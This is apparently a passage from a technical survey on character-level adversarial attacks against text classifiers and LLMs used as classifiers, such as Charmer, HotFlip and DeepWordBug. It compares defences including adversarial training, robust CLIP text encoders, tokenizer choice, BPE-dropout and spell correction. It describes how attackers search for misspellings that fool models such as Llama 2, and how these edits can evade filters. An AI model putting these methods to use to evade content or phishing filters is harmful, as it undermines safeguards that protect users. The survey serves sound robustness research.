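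SST-2 sentences have about 214 positions on average. With an alphabet of 68 characters, testing every edit would take 14,766 queries per step. Charmer uses about a ninth as many, with 214 to score the positions and 1,380 to try the characters at 20 of them. Trying more than 20 positions found few additional errors. Unlike DeepWordBug and TextBugger, Charmer rescores the positions after each edit.

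The table compares attacks on a BERT classifier for AG-News. The fast version of Charmer keeps only one position instead of 20.

| Attack | Success rate (%) | Mean edit distance | Mean time per text (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 60.5 | 11.8 | 0.8 |
| TextBugger | 50.9 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Greedy search of Pruthi and colleagues | 90.0 | 6.3 | 49.5 |
| Charmer, fast version | 95.9 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
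| Charmer | 98.5 | 3.7 | 8.7 |

The attacks that rank whole words are the fastest, but they fail on at least 40% of the stories and need at least three times as many edits as Charmer. Testing with them therefore makes this classifier look considerably more robust than it is.

Some of Charmer's advantage comes from having fewer restrictions rather than from better searching. Pruthi's attack cannot edit short words or the first and last letters of a word, whereas Charmer can edit any character, including spaces and punctuation. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer under similar restrictions on SST-2. Its success rate fell from 100% to 96.7%, still above the 90.9% of Pruthi's attack, and it needed 1.9 edits on average, compared with 2.2 for Pruthi's. Even this comparison slightly favours Charmer, because Pruthi's attack can only replace letters with their neighbours on the keyboard.

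Charmer has to query the target model thousands of times, and the texts it finds often don't work on other models. Abad Rocamora and colleagues took texts that had fooled one AG-News model and tried them on another, and fewer than 10% succeeded. The highest success rate on any dataset was 55%, on a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. An attacker can't count on such transfers, although TextBugger's success against commercial services shows that they can work.

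The same attack works on large language models used as classifiers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested Llama 2-Chat 7B and Vicuna 7B, two chat models from 2023. For film reviews, the prompt asked Llama 2 whether the review was positive or negative and ended with "The answer is". The model's classification was the answer with the higher probability of being the next word. The attacker could edit the review but not the instructions. Because these models are slow, the researchers used the fast version of Charmer and only considered edits within the ten most important tokens.

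| Task | Success on Llama 2 (%) | Mean edits | Success on Vicuna (%) | Mean edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review (SST-2) | 95.47 | 2.55 | 91.89 | 2.47 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 93.51 | 2.40 | 98.35 | 2.04 |
| Does the sentence follow from the paragraph? (RTE) | 97.10 | 1.68 | 89.05 | 1.56 |

On the reviews, DeepWordBug succeeded on only 51% of the texts for Llama 2 and 31% for Vicuna, and it used about twice as many edits. Both models are far behind current ones, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. They do show that two or three well-chosen edits could still fool a classifier with 7 billion parameters, more than 60 times as many as BERT's smaller version.

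### Training on random typos

One defence is to train the classifier on misspelled texts with their original labels. The misspellings can be random edits, as in typo augmentation, or edits that a search has found to harm the current model's predictions, as in adversarial training.

Pruthi and colleagues tried augmentation and adversarial training on BERT with SST-2. For augmentation, they added one randomly edited copy of each review and continued training. For adversarial training, they searched for edited reviews that fooled the current model, added them to the training data and trained on them, repeating this until accuracy under attack stopped improving on held-out reviews. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

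| Attack | No extra training | Random typos | Harmful typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| One swap | 64.1 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
| One deletion | 59.2 | 62.7 | 63.6 |
| One keyboard typo | 54.3 | 57.7 | 60.1 |
| One insertion | 46.2 | 43.6 | 50.0 |
| One edit of any type | 45.8 | 41.0 | 47.0 |
| Two edits of any type | 24.6 | 15.8 | 20.2 |

Augmentation helped by three or four points against swaps, deletions and keyboard typos. But it made the model more vulnerable to insertions, which were already the most harmful edits, and an attacker who can choose any type of edit can concentrate on those. Adversarial training gained only 1.2 points against one edit of any type. Against two edits, BERT did worse with either method than with no extra training.

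Augmentation did little better when the attacker could edit every word. Jones and colleagues added four randomly misspelled copies of each training text. BERT's average accuracy under their beam search rose from 6.6% to 12.2%, while its clean accuracy fell from 86.2% to 83.1%. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.7% to 15.4% on one task but fell from 10.0% to 1.0% on another. Since the search tried only a small sample of misspellings, the true robust accuracy is probably lower.

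These gains are small partly because random typos train the model for the average case. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 allowed edits to a text fool the classifier, and augmentation reduces that number to 5. Accuracy on random typos rises from 99% to 99.9%, but an attacker who can test all 5,000 edits still succeeds. To raise robust accuracy, training has to make every allowed edit to a text harmless, and a few randomly edited copies are unlikely to include the last harmful edits.

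Training on harmful edits found by a search protects a classifier only partly. Pruthi and colleagues observed that their models learned the altered training reviews well but failed when attacks misspelled words that had not been misspelled in training. A model that has learned to recognise "beuatiful" doesn't necessarily recognise "dwnbeat". The sentiment label also gives little help in learning to recognise misspelled words, since it doesn't identify which word was misspelled or what it should have been.

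### Training on edits that a search finds

Adversarial training has worked better in other experiments. Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip to make new altered texts throughout training and compared this method with several alternatives on AG-News.

| Training | Error on unaltered stories (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27 | 98.16 |
| With random replacements | 8.60 | 95.63 |
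| With noise added to the character embeddings | 8.03 | 87.43 |
| With HotFlip replacements | 7.65 | 69.32 |

Training on HotFlip's edits protected the classifier much better than training on random replacements or noise, and it also reduced errors on unaltered text. The attack still succeeded against this classifier more than two thirds of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to the different searches used in training and in the test. To save time during training, they made all the replacements at once after a single backward pass, but the attacker in the test used beam search. They also trained and tested with replacements only, so the result doesn't cover insertions or deletions.

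Charmer made a larger difference for BERT. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained one version on SST-2 with one-edit attacks and another with TextGrad, an attack that substitutes whole words. They then attacked each model with one character edit and, separately, with word substitutions. The results for the two adversarially trained models are averages over five runs.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Success of one character edit (%) | Success of word substitutions (%) |
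|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43 | 64.02 | 95.16 |
| With Charmer | 87.20 | 20.34 | 95.17 |
| With word substitutions | 80.94 | 67.34 | 71.36 |

Multiplying clean accuracy by the share of attacks that failed gives an accuracy under attack of about 33% for ordinary training and 69% for training with Charmer. Training with Charmer lowers clean accuracy by 5 points.

No experiment directly explains why this gain is so much larger than the 1.2 points in Pruthi's study, which also used a BERT model and the same dataset. One likely reason is that Charmer searched for a harmful edit to each sentence as the model changed, while Pruthi and colleagues added a random selection of successful edits between rounds of training. In testing, Pruthi's attack tried every edit its rules allowed, while Charmer tried only those at its 20 chosen positions and may have missed some errors. Charmer also served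 as both the training method and the test, so the model may have adapted to Charmer's way of searching.

Robustness did not carry over between character edits and word substitutions. Training on Charmer's character edits did not protect against word substitutions. Training on word substitutions raised the success rate of character edits by 3.32 points, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues take as evidence that it harms character-level robustness. That evidence is weak, because the success rate had a standard deviation of 4.87 points across runs. The evidence is much stronger that this training gave no protection against character edits, and it lowered clean accuracy by more than 11 points.

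### Why gradient steps don't carry over to subwords

For images, researchers usually approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, moves the image back into the allowed range if it has left it, and repeats. Letters can't be changed slightly, so a natural idea is to apply the same method to a text's embeddings, which can.

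A typo can change the number of tokens. Suppose a review has ten tokens, one of which is "beautiful", and the tokenizer splits "beuatiful" into four. The original embedding is a table with 10 rows, and the new one has 13. Projected gradient descent adds a table of small numbers, $\delta$, to the original embedding. $\delta$ must also have 10 rows, so it cannot produce the embedding of the misspelled review. Jones and colleagues therefore ruled the method out for BERT.

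To get around this, Abad Rocamora and colleagues padded the embeddings of all the candidate texts to the same length, mixed them with weights that add up to 1, and used gradients to adjust the weights. The attack then picked the text with the largest weight. On AG-News, this version succeeded 86.9% of the time with 7.3 edits on average, while ordinary Charmer succeeded 98.5% of the time with 3.7. The gradient version was less than a second faster. The mixture doesn't correspond to any real text, so the text with the largest weight may not contain the most harmful typo.

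A model can still be trained with small noise added to the embeddings, but this doesn't prepare it for typos that break up tokens. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, plotted the embeddings of edited sentences and found that most word-level edits stayed within the region around the original that such noise covers, but many character-level edits fell outside it. Changes of case usually stayed inside because the word tends to remain a single token.

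Their solution is to use the gradient to choose among real typos instead of creating an artificial input. Let $S_x$ be the set of all single-character variants of a text $x$, $E(x)$ its embedding and $g$ the gradient of the loss at $E(x)$. The method trains on

$$z^*=\arg\max_{z\in S_x}\,\langle g,\;E(z)-E(x)\rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product, which is large if the typo moves the embedding in a direction that raises the loss. This is the same linear estimate as in HotFlip, applied to whole texts. It is probably less accurate here because a typo that breaks up a token moves the embedding a long way. Training adds typos chosen this way to part of each batch and embedding noise to the rest.

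Cohen and colleagues tested the method on BLESS, a dataset for classifying the relation between two words. They trained DeBERTa-v3, a subword model similar to BERT, on 1,000 examples with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Unaltered | Character deleted | Characters swapped | Character doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 68.5 |
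| Random embedding noise | 89.1 | 61.2 | 57.2 | 69.4 |
| Worst-case embedding noise | 89.8 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 68.7 |
| Worst-case noise and chosen typos | 89.6 | 65.1 | 62.8 | 72.5 |

Training with embedding noise made almost no difference, even when the noise was chosen using gradients. Training on real typos raised accuracy on text with typos by four to six points, with hardly any loss on unaltered text. The test typos were random, so these figures measure resistance to accidental typos, and robust accuracy could be far lower. The comparison also didn't include a model trained on random typos, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing harmful typos and how much from seeing any typos at all.

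### Robust text encoders for CLIP

*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) does make that comparison, using CLIP. CLIP is a family of models that turn images and captions into vectors in a shared space, so that a caption's vector lies close to those of the images it describes. Image generators use its text encoder, which converts the captions, and developers use CLIP to filter datasets and detect explicit content. The paper uses a method called LEAF to train CLIP's text encoders to resist character edits.

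LEAF needs no labels. It trains the encoder $f_\theta$ to give an altered caption $S'$ nearly the same vector as the original encoder $f_{\mathrm{CLIP}}$ gives the unaltered caption $S$:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{S_i':\,d(S_i,S_i')\le k}\big\lVert f_{\mathrm{CLIP}}(S_i)-f_\theta(S_i')\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $d$ is Levenshtein distance. The new encoder stays close to the old one on unaltered text, so developers can swap it into an existing system without retraining the rest.

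Charmer could perform the inner search, but the number of texts it tests depends on the caption's length, which makes it hard to process many captions together. LEAF tries a space at each of $\rho$ random positions in a caption and keeps the position with the highest loss. It then tries $\rho$ random characters there and keeps the one with the highest loss. Every caption therefore takes $2\rho$ tests, whatever its length. The table shows how much computation this saves for one of the smaller CLIP models after one pass through the training data, with accuracy measured on AG-News.

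| Search used in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack accuracy, one edit (%) | Seconds to attack 128 captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer, 20 positions | 76.7 | 60.2 | 118.2 |
| Charmer, 1 position | 76.4 | 60.2 | 15.2 |
| LEAF, $\rho=50$ | 76.6 | 59.8 | 3.2 |
| LEAF, $\rho=20$ | 76.9 | 58.3 | 1.8 |

The final models were trained on 80,000 captions for 30 passes. At the speeds in the table, the attacks alone would take about 26 days with 20-position Charmer and 17 hours with LEAF at $\rho=50$. Using LEAF instead of Charmer causes a negligible loss of accuracy, so a training attack evidently doesn't have to find the worst edit.

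With $\rho=1$, LEAF has only one candidate edit, so the edit is random. Training on these random edits raised a larger CLIP model's accuracy under attack on AG-News by 9.9 points, compared with 18.7 points for $\rho=50$. Random typos thus provided about half the benefit, and did much better than they did for BERT in Pruthi's study. The objective may explain some of the difference, because it directly compares the vectors of the altered and unaltered captions, which gives a more detailed signal than a sentiment label.

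To classify news stories, the researchers chose an image or a short description for each topic, and the model picked the topic whose vector was closest to the story's. The models had no training on AG-News itself. The next table shows the effect of replacing only the text encoder when Charmer attacks with one edit.

| CLIP model | Clean accuracy, before → after (%) | Attack accuracy, before → after (%) | Accuracy on images, before → after (%) |
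|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 74.4 → 73.9 | 44.7 → 60.1 | 76.4 → 73.4 |
| ViT-H/14 | 71.1 → 71.1 | 37.6 → 50.2 | 77.2 → 77.0 |
| ViT-g/14 | 67.3 → 67.3 | 35.8 → 47.4 | 77.8 → 76.3 |

Accuracy under attack rose by 12 to 15 points, with almost no loss of clean accuracy on the news stories. For ViT-L/14, training with one edit also helped against attacks with up to five edits, although the original encoder was almost always wrong with four or more. One edit still reduces accuracy from 73.9% to 60.1% in the best of these models.

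The choice of which edits to allow in training affected how much accuracy the model lost. One edit can turn "bear" into "beer" or "stop" into "shop", and an encoder that learns to give both words the same vector loses information it needs. When Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues allowed such edits, one model's accuracy on images fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. For the final models, they accepted an edit only if it reduced the number of English words in the caption, according to a standard word list. This largely preserved accuracy on images and still improved robustness to typos. However, the check depends on the word list, and in their tests it allowed "grass" to become "grads".

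## How subword tokenization magnifies a small edit

The training methods above adapt the model to typos but leave its tokenizer unchanged, so a misspelled word still reaches the model as a different sequence of tokens. One wrong letter can turn a single familiar token into three or four unrelated ones.

### Splitting a word, then misspelling it

The most common way to build a subword vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE). It starts with single characters as tokens. It then counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a training text, adds the most frequent pair as a new token, and repeats these two steps until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Suppose the training text contains "movie" six times, "move" four times, "pie" three times and "most" twice.

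| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | Tokens in "movie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | m, o, v, i, e |
| 1 | m + o | 12 | mo, v, i, e |
| 2 | mo + v | 10 | mov, i, e |
| 3 | i + e | 9 | mov, ie |
| 4 | mov + ie | 6 | movie |

The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order, so "movie" becomes one token. In the typo "mvoie", the "m" and "o" are no longer adjacent, so step 1 can't apply, and neither can steps 2 and 4, which depend on it. Only step 3 still applies, leaving the four tokens "m", "v", "o" and "ie". Deleting the "o" from "movie" gives "mvie", which becomes "m", "v" and "ie".

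WordPiece, the method behind BERT's tokenizer, also merges pairs, but it chooses the pair that most increases the likelihood of the training text. A common way to do this is to divide the pair's count by the product of its two parts' counts. In the example, "s" and "t" score $2/(2\times2)=0.5$, while "m" and "o" score $12/(12\times12)\approx0.08$. The letters in each pair always occur together, but "s" and "t" are much rarer, so WordPiece would merge them first.

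WordPiece also splits new words differently. It takes the longest token that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches what follows, and so on. The prefix "##" marks a token that continues a word. If no token in the vocabulary matches at some step, the whole word becomes UNK.

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) shows how real tokenizers split "doctor" and the typo "doctro". In the table, mBERT is the multilingual version of BERT. ByT5 reads bytes, the units in which computers store text, and an unaccented English letter takes up one byte.

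| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT (WordPiece) | doctor | doc, ##tro |
| GPT-4o (BPE) | doctor | doct, ro |
| Llama-3.2 (BPE) | doctor | do, ct, ro |
| Comma (BPE) | do, ctor | doc, tro |
| ByT5 (bytes) | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o |

None of the four subword tokenizers keeps any token from the correct spelling. Splitting the word into bytes gives the same six tokens, with only the last two swapped.

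Not every typo splits a word into several tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer trained on web pages full of the typo "teh" is likely to have a token for it. Common typos may therefore do less harm than rare misspellings, which an attacker is free to choose.

### Fragments in place of a familiar word

Training adjusts a model's vector for "doctor" each time the word appears, so the vector comes to reflect how people use it. The vector for "doc" also reflects other uses, such as an abbreviation of "document", and the vector for "##tro" reflects unrelated words that have those letters in the middle or at the end. The model has to infer from context that "doc" and "##tro" together mean "doctor".

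Unusual tokens can cause errors even if the spelling is correct. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this by splitting correctly spelled text into unusual tokens, such as "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" for "revolution". They trained a Llama model with about a billion parameters to answer questions about the letters in words, such as which of four words ends in "o". Its accuracy was 94.0% with the usual splits and 29.8 percentage points lower with random ones.

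That task depends on spelling far more than most. On more general questions, random splits lowered the score of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters much less, by 6.8 points on school science and 1.9 on everyday physical reasoning. Larger models can partly rebuild words from fragments. Jain, Day and Can (2026) found in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* that this tolerance of other splits develops gradually during training.

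*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) separates the effect of the vectors from that of the extra tokens by comparing two small language models with the same tokenizer. A typo lengthens the input equally for both, by about 8% on average. One model learns an unrelated vector for each token. The other builds each vector from the token's bytes and their positions, so tokens with similar spellings get similar vectors. On 110 pairs of prompts with and without a typo, the second model's predictions changed less on every overall measure. Unrelated vectors therefore explain at least some of the damage, although both models failed badly on a few severe typos.

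### A longer sequence

Splitting a word also moves every token after it. Steger and colleagues use a bound on the resulting change in a proof about alternative splits, and it applies equally to typos. Write a text $s$ as a matrix $H(s)$ whose columns are one-hot vectors, one for each token. If $W$ is the matrix of token vectors, the model's input is $W H(s)$. Replacing one token changes two entries of its column by 1 each, so the column changes by a vector of length $\sqrt2$. If $k$ columns differ between $s$ and the altered text $s'$, then

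$$\lVert W H(s)-W H(s')\rVert \le \lVert W\rVert\,\sqrt{2k}.$$

If each correctly spelled word is one token, "the movie was miserable" has four tokens. With a whole-word tokenizer, misspelling "movie" changes one column, so $k=1$. The BPE tokenizer from the example splits "mvoie" into four tokens, so the text grows to seven. When the original is padded with three empty tokens, the two versions differ in six columns, and the bound is $\sqrt6\approx2.4$ times as high as with the whole-word tokenizer.

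This upper limit exaggerates the harm, because "was" and "miserable" are still in the text, three places later, and language models usually handle such shifts well.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that models with very different designs got worse at nearly the same rate when whole words were removed or altered, but at different rates when the errors were in characters. They attribute this to tokenization, because one character edit disturbs the token sequence far more than dropping a whole word does. But the tokenizer doesn't fully determine how robust a model is to noise. Eight text encoders that had reacted very differently to noise behaved almost alike after brief extra training with the same objective.

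In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and Akhil P (2026) tested 16 kinds of character-level change on a classifier that chooses between named options. The more a change increased the number of tokens, the more correct answers the classifier lost. The rank correlation between the two was 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

This correlation is weaker evidence about typos than it looks. Most of the changes insert invisible characters or replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. Changes that add many tokens also destroy many familiar ones, so the extra length may not cause the harm.

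### More options for the attacker

Each misspelling of a word can produce a different sequence of subword tokens, which gives an attacker more inputs to try. Pruthi and colleagues used this to explain the results of their 2019 comparison of input formats. After one edit chosen by an attacker, the whole-word classifier kept 74% of its original accuracy, compared with 51% for BERT and 46% for the character classifier.

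Their results for each type of edit support the explanation. The table gives accuracy in per cent after one chosen edit.

| Edit | Whole words | Words and characters | Characters | Subwords (BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 64.3 | 63.9 | 53.6 | 64.1 |
| Deletion | 63.7 | 62.8 | 48.8 | 59.2 |
| Keyboard typo | 60.2 | 58.4 | 40.8 | 54.3 |
| Insertion | 60.0 | 57.8 | 33.8 | 46.2 |

Under the attack's rules, "beautiful" has 6 possible swaps, 7 deletions and 201 insertions. A whole-word classifier receives the unknown-word token (UNK) in nearly every case, so the extra insertions hardly help the attacker. The whole-word classifier's accuracy was only 4.3 points lower under insertions than under swaps. The gap was 17.9 points for BERT and 19.8 for the character classifier.

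To see roughly how much the number of options can matter, suppose each distinct input has a 1% chance of fooling the classifier, independently of the others. Against a whole-word classifier, a review with ten editable words gives an attacker about ten distinct inputs, one for each word that can become UNK. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 10%. Against a subword classifier, the 201 insertions into "beautiful" alone raise that chance to $1-0.99^{201}$, or about 87%. Real edits to the same word tend to succeed or fail together, so the true difference is smaller.

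The number of options can't be the whole explanation. The classifier that reads words and characters also gets a different input for each misspelling, yet it did almost as well as the whole-word classifier. When a word is misspelled, usually about two thirds of the numbers in that classifier's input for the word still come from the UNK vector, which probably limits how far the spelling can shift its prediction. Pruthi and colleagues later use the share of edits that produce distinct inputs, which they call sensitivity, to compare spelling correctors.

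### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizer

BERT and the small networks of 2019 differ in much more than their input. Altıntaş and colleagues isolated the effect of the tokenizer by training 14 language models with the same design, each with about a billion parameters, not counting its token vectors. Each model used a different existing tokenizer, but all were trained on text from the same five-language collection, and tokens shared by several vocabularies started with the same vectors. Below, a name such as "ByT5" or "GPT-4o" means the new model with that tokenizer, not the original model.

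The researchers then tested the models on easy multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is, and on altered versions written by native speakers. They measured the relative loss of accuracy, so a model that falls from 90% to 72% has lost 20%. The table shows the results for six of the tokenizers on English questions. All figures except vocabulary size are percentages.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | Clean accuracy | Loss from keyboard errors | Loss from deleted characters | Loss from typos like "doctro" |
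|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | 259 | 90 | 19 | 9 | 17 |
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 88 | 22 | 4 | 8 |
| Comma | 64,000 | 95 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| mBERT | 110,000 | 93 | 24 | 14 | 11 |
| Llama-3.2 | 128,256 | 100 | 12 | 17 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 93 | 13 | 18 | 24 |
| Average of all 14 | – | 95 | 18 | 13 | 15 |

No tokenizer was the most robust in all three tests. TokenMonster and Llama-3.2 lost the least accuracy from typos, but TokenMonster did worse than average on keyboard errors and Llama-3.2 did worse than average on deletions. These rankings are based on few questions. The English part of the benchmark has 1,180 altered questions covering 42 kinds of change, or about 28 per kind, so a ten-point difference may amount to about three answers.

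Averages across the noise tests in all five languages are more reliable. Comma, ByT5 and TokenMonster each lost 18% on average, while the other 11 tokenizers lost between 22% and 25%. The noise included missing spaces and scanning errors as well as typos. Altıntaş and colleagues observed that tokenizers which keep whole words as single tokens tended to lose more, because a typo breaks the word into unfamiliar pieces, but they found no significant correlation between robustness and the average number of tokens per word.

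They suggest that TokenMonster did well because it splits a given word more consistently. For instance, many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a leading space, while TokenMonster has one. They haven't tested this explanation separately, and TokenMonster's clean accuracy was the lowest of the 14.

Some misspellings cause errors without splitting a word into more tokens. Changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week made 6 of the 14 models answer incorrectly. Both words are single tokens, so a better tokenizer can't prevent that kind of error.

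All these errors were written in advance, without a search for edits that would harm a particular model. The losses therefore reflect how well the tokenizers handle ordinary mistakes. A determined attacker could do far more damage.

### Random splits during training

A model trained with "doctor" only as a single token has had no reason to learn that the word can start with the token "doc". One remedy is to split words randomly during training. *BPE-Dropout* (2019) does this by skipping some merges at random. In the earlier example, skipping step 4 splits "movie" into "mov" and "ie", and skipping step 1 gives "m", "o", "v" and "ie". The typo "mvoie" consists of the same four tokens in a different order, so it should be closer to the inputs that a model trained this way has seen. *MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022) adapts the idea to WordPiece by ignoring random vocabulary entries when searching for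 the longest match. It may split "characteristics" into "characteristic" and "s".

The best evidence that BPE-dropout helps with typos comes from machine translation. The 2019 experiments deleted, inserted or replaced a character in about 10% of the words and measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. In one test, an ordinary model's score fell from 27.41 on clean text to 24.45 on misspelled text. With BPE-dropout it fell from 28.01 to 26.03, so random splits reduced the drop by about a third and slightly improved the clean score.

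*Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) also found that training with random splits (BPE-dropout) made translation models more robust. Misspellings still lowered their scores, to 84% and 90% of the original values in two tests.

Steger and colleagues tried several newer methods of random splitting on the letter questions described earlier. With enough random splits in training, unusual splits lowered accuracy by about half a point instead of 29.8 points, and accuracy on normally split text did not fall. When they searched for the most harmful way to split each question, accuracy fell to 6.1% for the ordinary model and 69.6% for the one trained with the best of the new methods.

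These gains don't carry over directly to typos. Someone who sends a message to a spam filter controls its spelling but can't make the filter's tokenizer split a correctly spelled word in an unusual way. A misspelled word may also contain tokens that no split of the correct word contains. For example, mBERT's tokenizer produces the token "##tro" from "doctro", and no random split of "doctor" can produce it.

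Steger and colleagues tested one small model (50 million parameters) on TokSuite questions. Training it with random subword splits from the start raised its accuracy on questions with keyboard errors from 29% to 41%. The exact figures match 12 and 17 correct answers out of 41, so the gain may be largely due to chance. Overall accuracy on the benchmark fell slightly, from 37.5% to 36.2%.

Training from the start with random splits also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 29.8 to 53.1. Using random splits only in a later stage of training avoids most of this loss, because the model can train on questions with unusual splits and answers with normal ones. Neither approach slows the finished model. But a model trained either way still receives a different input for nearly every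 misspelling, so the attacker has as many options as before.

### Reading bytes or characters

Some models avoid subword tokens altogether. *Token-free Models for Sarcasm Detection* (2025) describes three early designs, all from 2021:

- CANINE reads characters and shortens the sequence before most of the computation.
- ByT5 reads bytes, and is otherwise much like the subword model T5, but with more of its layers devoted to reading the input.
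- Charformer learns to combine short runs of characters into larger units while it trains for its task.

ByT5 did better than T5 on noisy text and on tasks that depend on spelling. Charformer mostly outperformed subword models on noisy text too.

More recent results also favour smaller units, though not in every test. *KOMBO* (2026) compares Korean language models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with random typos at rates of up to 40%. As typos became more common, accuracy fell steeply for subword models but only gradually for models that process characters or the individual letters that make up a Korean character.

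In TokSuite, the model that read bytes lost 6% of its accuracy on common English spelling mistakes, compared with an average of 14% for all the models. On Turkish keyboard errors it lost 13%, compared with an average of 24%. But it did slightly worse than average on English keyboard errors and typos like "doctro", so reading bytes doesn't guarantee robustness even to ordinary mistakes.

The main drawback of ByT5's tokenizer is longer input. It averages 4.40 tokens per English word, while the other 13 tokenizers average between 1.14 and 1.75. A standard language model compares every token with every other, so a text with 3.5 times as many tokens requires about 12 times as many comparisons. The extra length also makes training less efficient. Each TokSuite model was trained on about 100 billion tokens, equal to 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and between 216 and 477 gigabytes for the rest. ByT5's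 clean accuracy over all the questions was 80%, compared with an average of 84%.

According to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026), byte-level models still consistently trail subword models in training efficiency and in performance on practical tasks. Newer designs such as the Byte Latent Transformer are meant to improve efficiency by learning to group bytes into longer units of varying length. Altıntaş and colleagues left these designs out of their comparison because the grouping is part of the model, so they couldn't change it while keeping everything else the same.

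The poor result for characters in 2019 is consistent with the later findings. Pruthi and colleagues let an attacker choose the worst edit for each review, while the Korean and TokSuite experiments used random or prewritten errors. A model can read most misspellings correctly and still fail on one of the hundreds an attacker can try. The 2019 character classifier was also a very small network that had to learn English spelling from a few thousand film reviews. Much larger models trained on billions of words should recognise misspellings far better.

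Large size and pretraining don't make a model immune to edits chosen by an attacker, however. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers* (2020) attacked BERT models that read Chinese one character at a time and found them vulnerable whether or not the attacker could see their parameters. This result is only loosely comparable to English, because a Chinese character often carries the meaning of a whole word, so replacing one can change a sentence much more than replacing a letter does.

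## Correcting the spelling before classification

A developer can put a spell corrector in front of the classifier instead of preparing the classifier itself for misspelled words. The corrector fixes misspelled words before the tokenizer splits them. If it turns "beuatiful" back into "beautiful", the classifier receives the token it knows. One corrector can serve any number of classifiers. Pruthi and colleagues point out that it can also be trained on unlabeled text, because a program can misspell words in ordinary sentences and use the original words as the correct answers. According to Sperduti and Moreo, companies commonly correct spelling before they classify text.

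### Picking the nearest word

The simplest corrector looks up each word in a dictionary and replaces any word it doesn't find with the dictionary word at the smallest edit distance, using frequency to break ties. This works for "beautifull", but not for "aut", which could mean "at" or "aunt". "At" is much more frequent, so the corrector chooses it even in "my aut lives in Leeds".

The intended word may not be the nearest one either. *Joint Character-Level Word Embedding and Adversarial Stability Training to Defend Adversarial Text* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a restaurant review that begins "never coming here again". Changing "never" to "enver" flipped a classifier's prediction from negative to positive. "Enver" is two Levenshtein edits from "never" but only one from "ever" and "enter", so a nearest-word corrector would choose one of those and lose the negation.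 The Python tool autocorrect also failed to restore "never". The Damerau variant counts a swap of adjacent letters as one edit, so "never" would only tie with the other two.

Spelling correctors can introduce errors into text that has no typos by changing names. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies robots that follow written commands, notes that a corrector can replace a rare but valid object name with a more common word. A larger dictionary would include more names, but also more words that an attacker can produce with a typo, and the corrector leaves dictionary words unchanged. Even with a smaller dictionary, it misses "bust" in place of "best" because "bust" is a common word. Correctors can also miss words with digits or punctuation inside them.

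Relying heavily on word frequency also leads correctors to make unnecessary edits. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) rejected pyspellchecker for this reason after comparing several correctors for a phishing filter in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*. Some words have more than one correct spelling. Sperduti and Moreo give the example of "labor" and "labour", which a classifier should treat alike.

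### Weighing words against typing errors

Noisy-channel correction treats the typed string $s$ as a garbled copy of an intended word $w$. It chooses the word

$$\hat{w}=\arg\max_{w}\;P(w)\,P(s\mid w).$$

$P(w)$ is the probability that the writer intended the word $w$. Developers can estimate it from word frequencies or with a language model that takes the surrounding words into account. $P(s\mid w)$ is the probability that someone who intends $w$ types $s$, which developers can estimate from a collection of typos. By Bayes' rule, the word with the highest product $P(w)P(s\mid w)$ is the most probable word given that the writer typed $s$.

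Suppose a spelling corrector has to replace "aut" with either "at" or "aunt". Suppose also that "at" is 250 times as frequent as "aunt", but people drop the "n" from "aunt" ten times as often as they add a "u" to "at". Combining word frequencies with typo rates makes "at" 25 times as likely as "aunt". In "my aut lives in Leeds", however, a language model might give "aunt" 1,000 times the probability of "at". Using that ratio in place of the word frequencies makes "aunt" 10,000 times as likely as "at".

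These probabilities describe ordinary typing. An attacker can search for a misspelling that the formula corrects to the wrong word, even if people rarely type it by accident.

### A recogniser that ignores the order of inner letters

Pruthi and colleagues corrected spelling with a neural network that builds on a 2017 design by Sakaguchi and colleagues. The network represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered bag of the letters in between. "Beautiful" becomes "b", "l" and a bag containing a, e, f, i, t and two u's. The three parts form a list of 198 numbers, because each part has one number for each of 66 possible characters.

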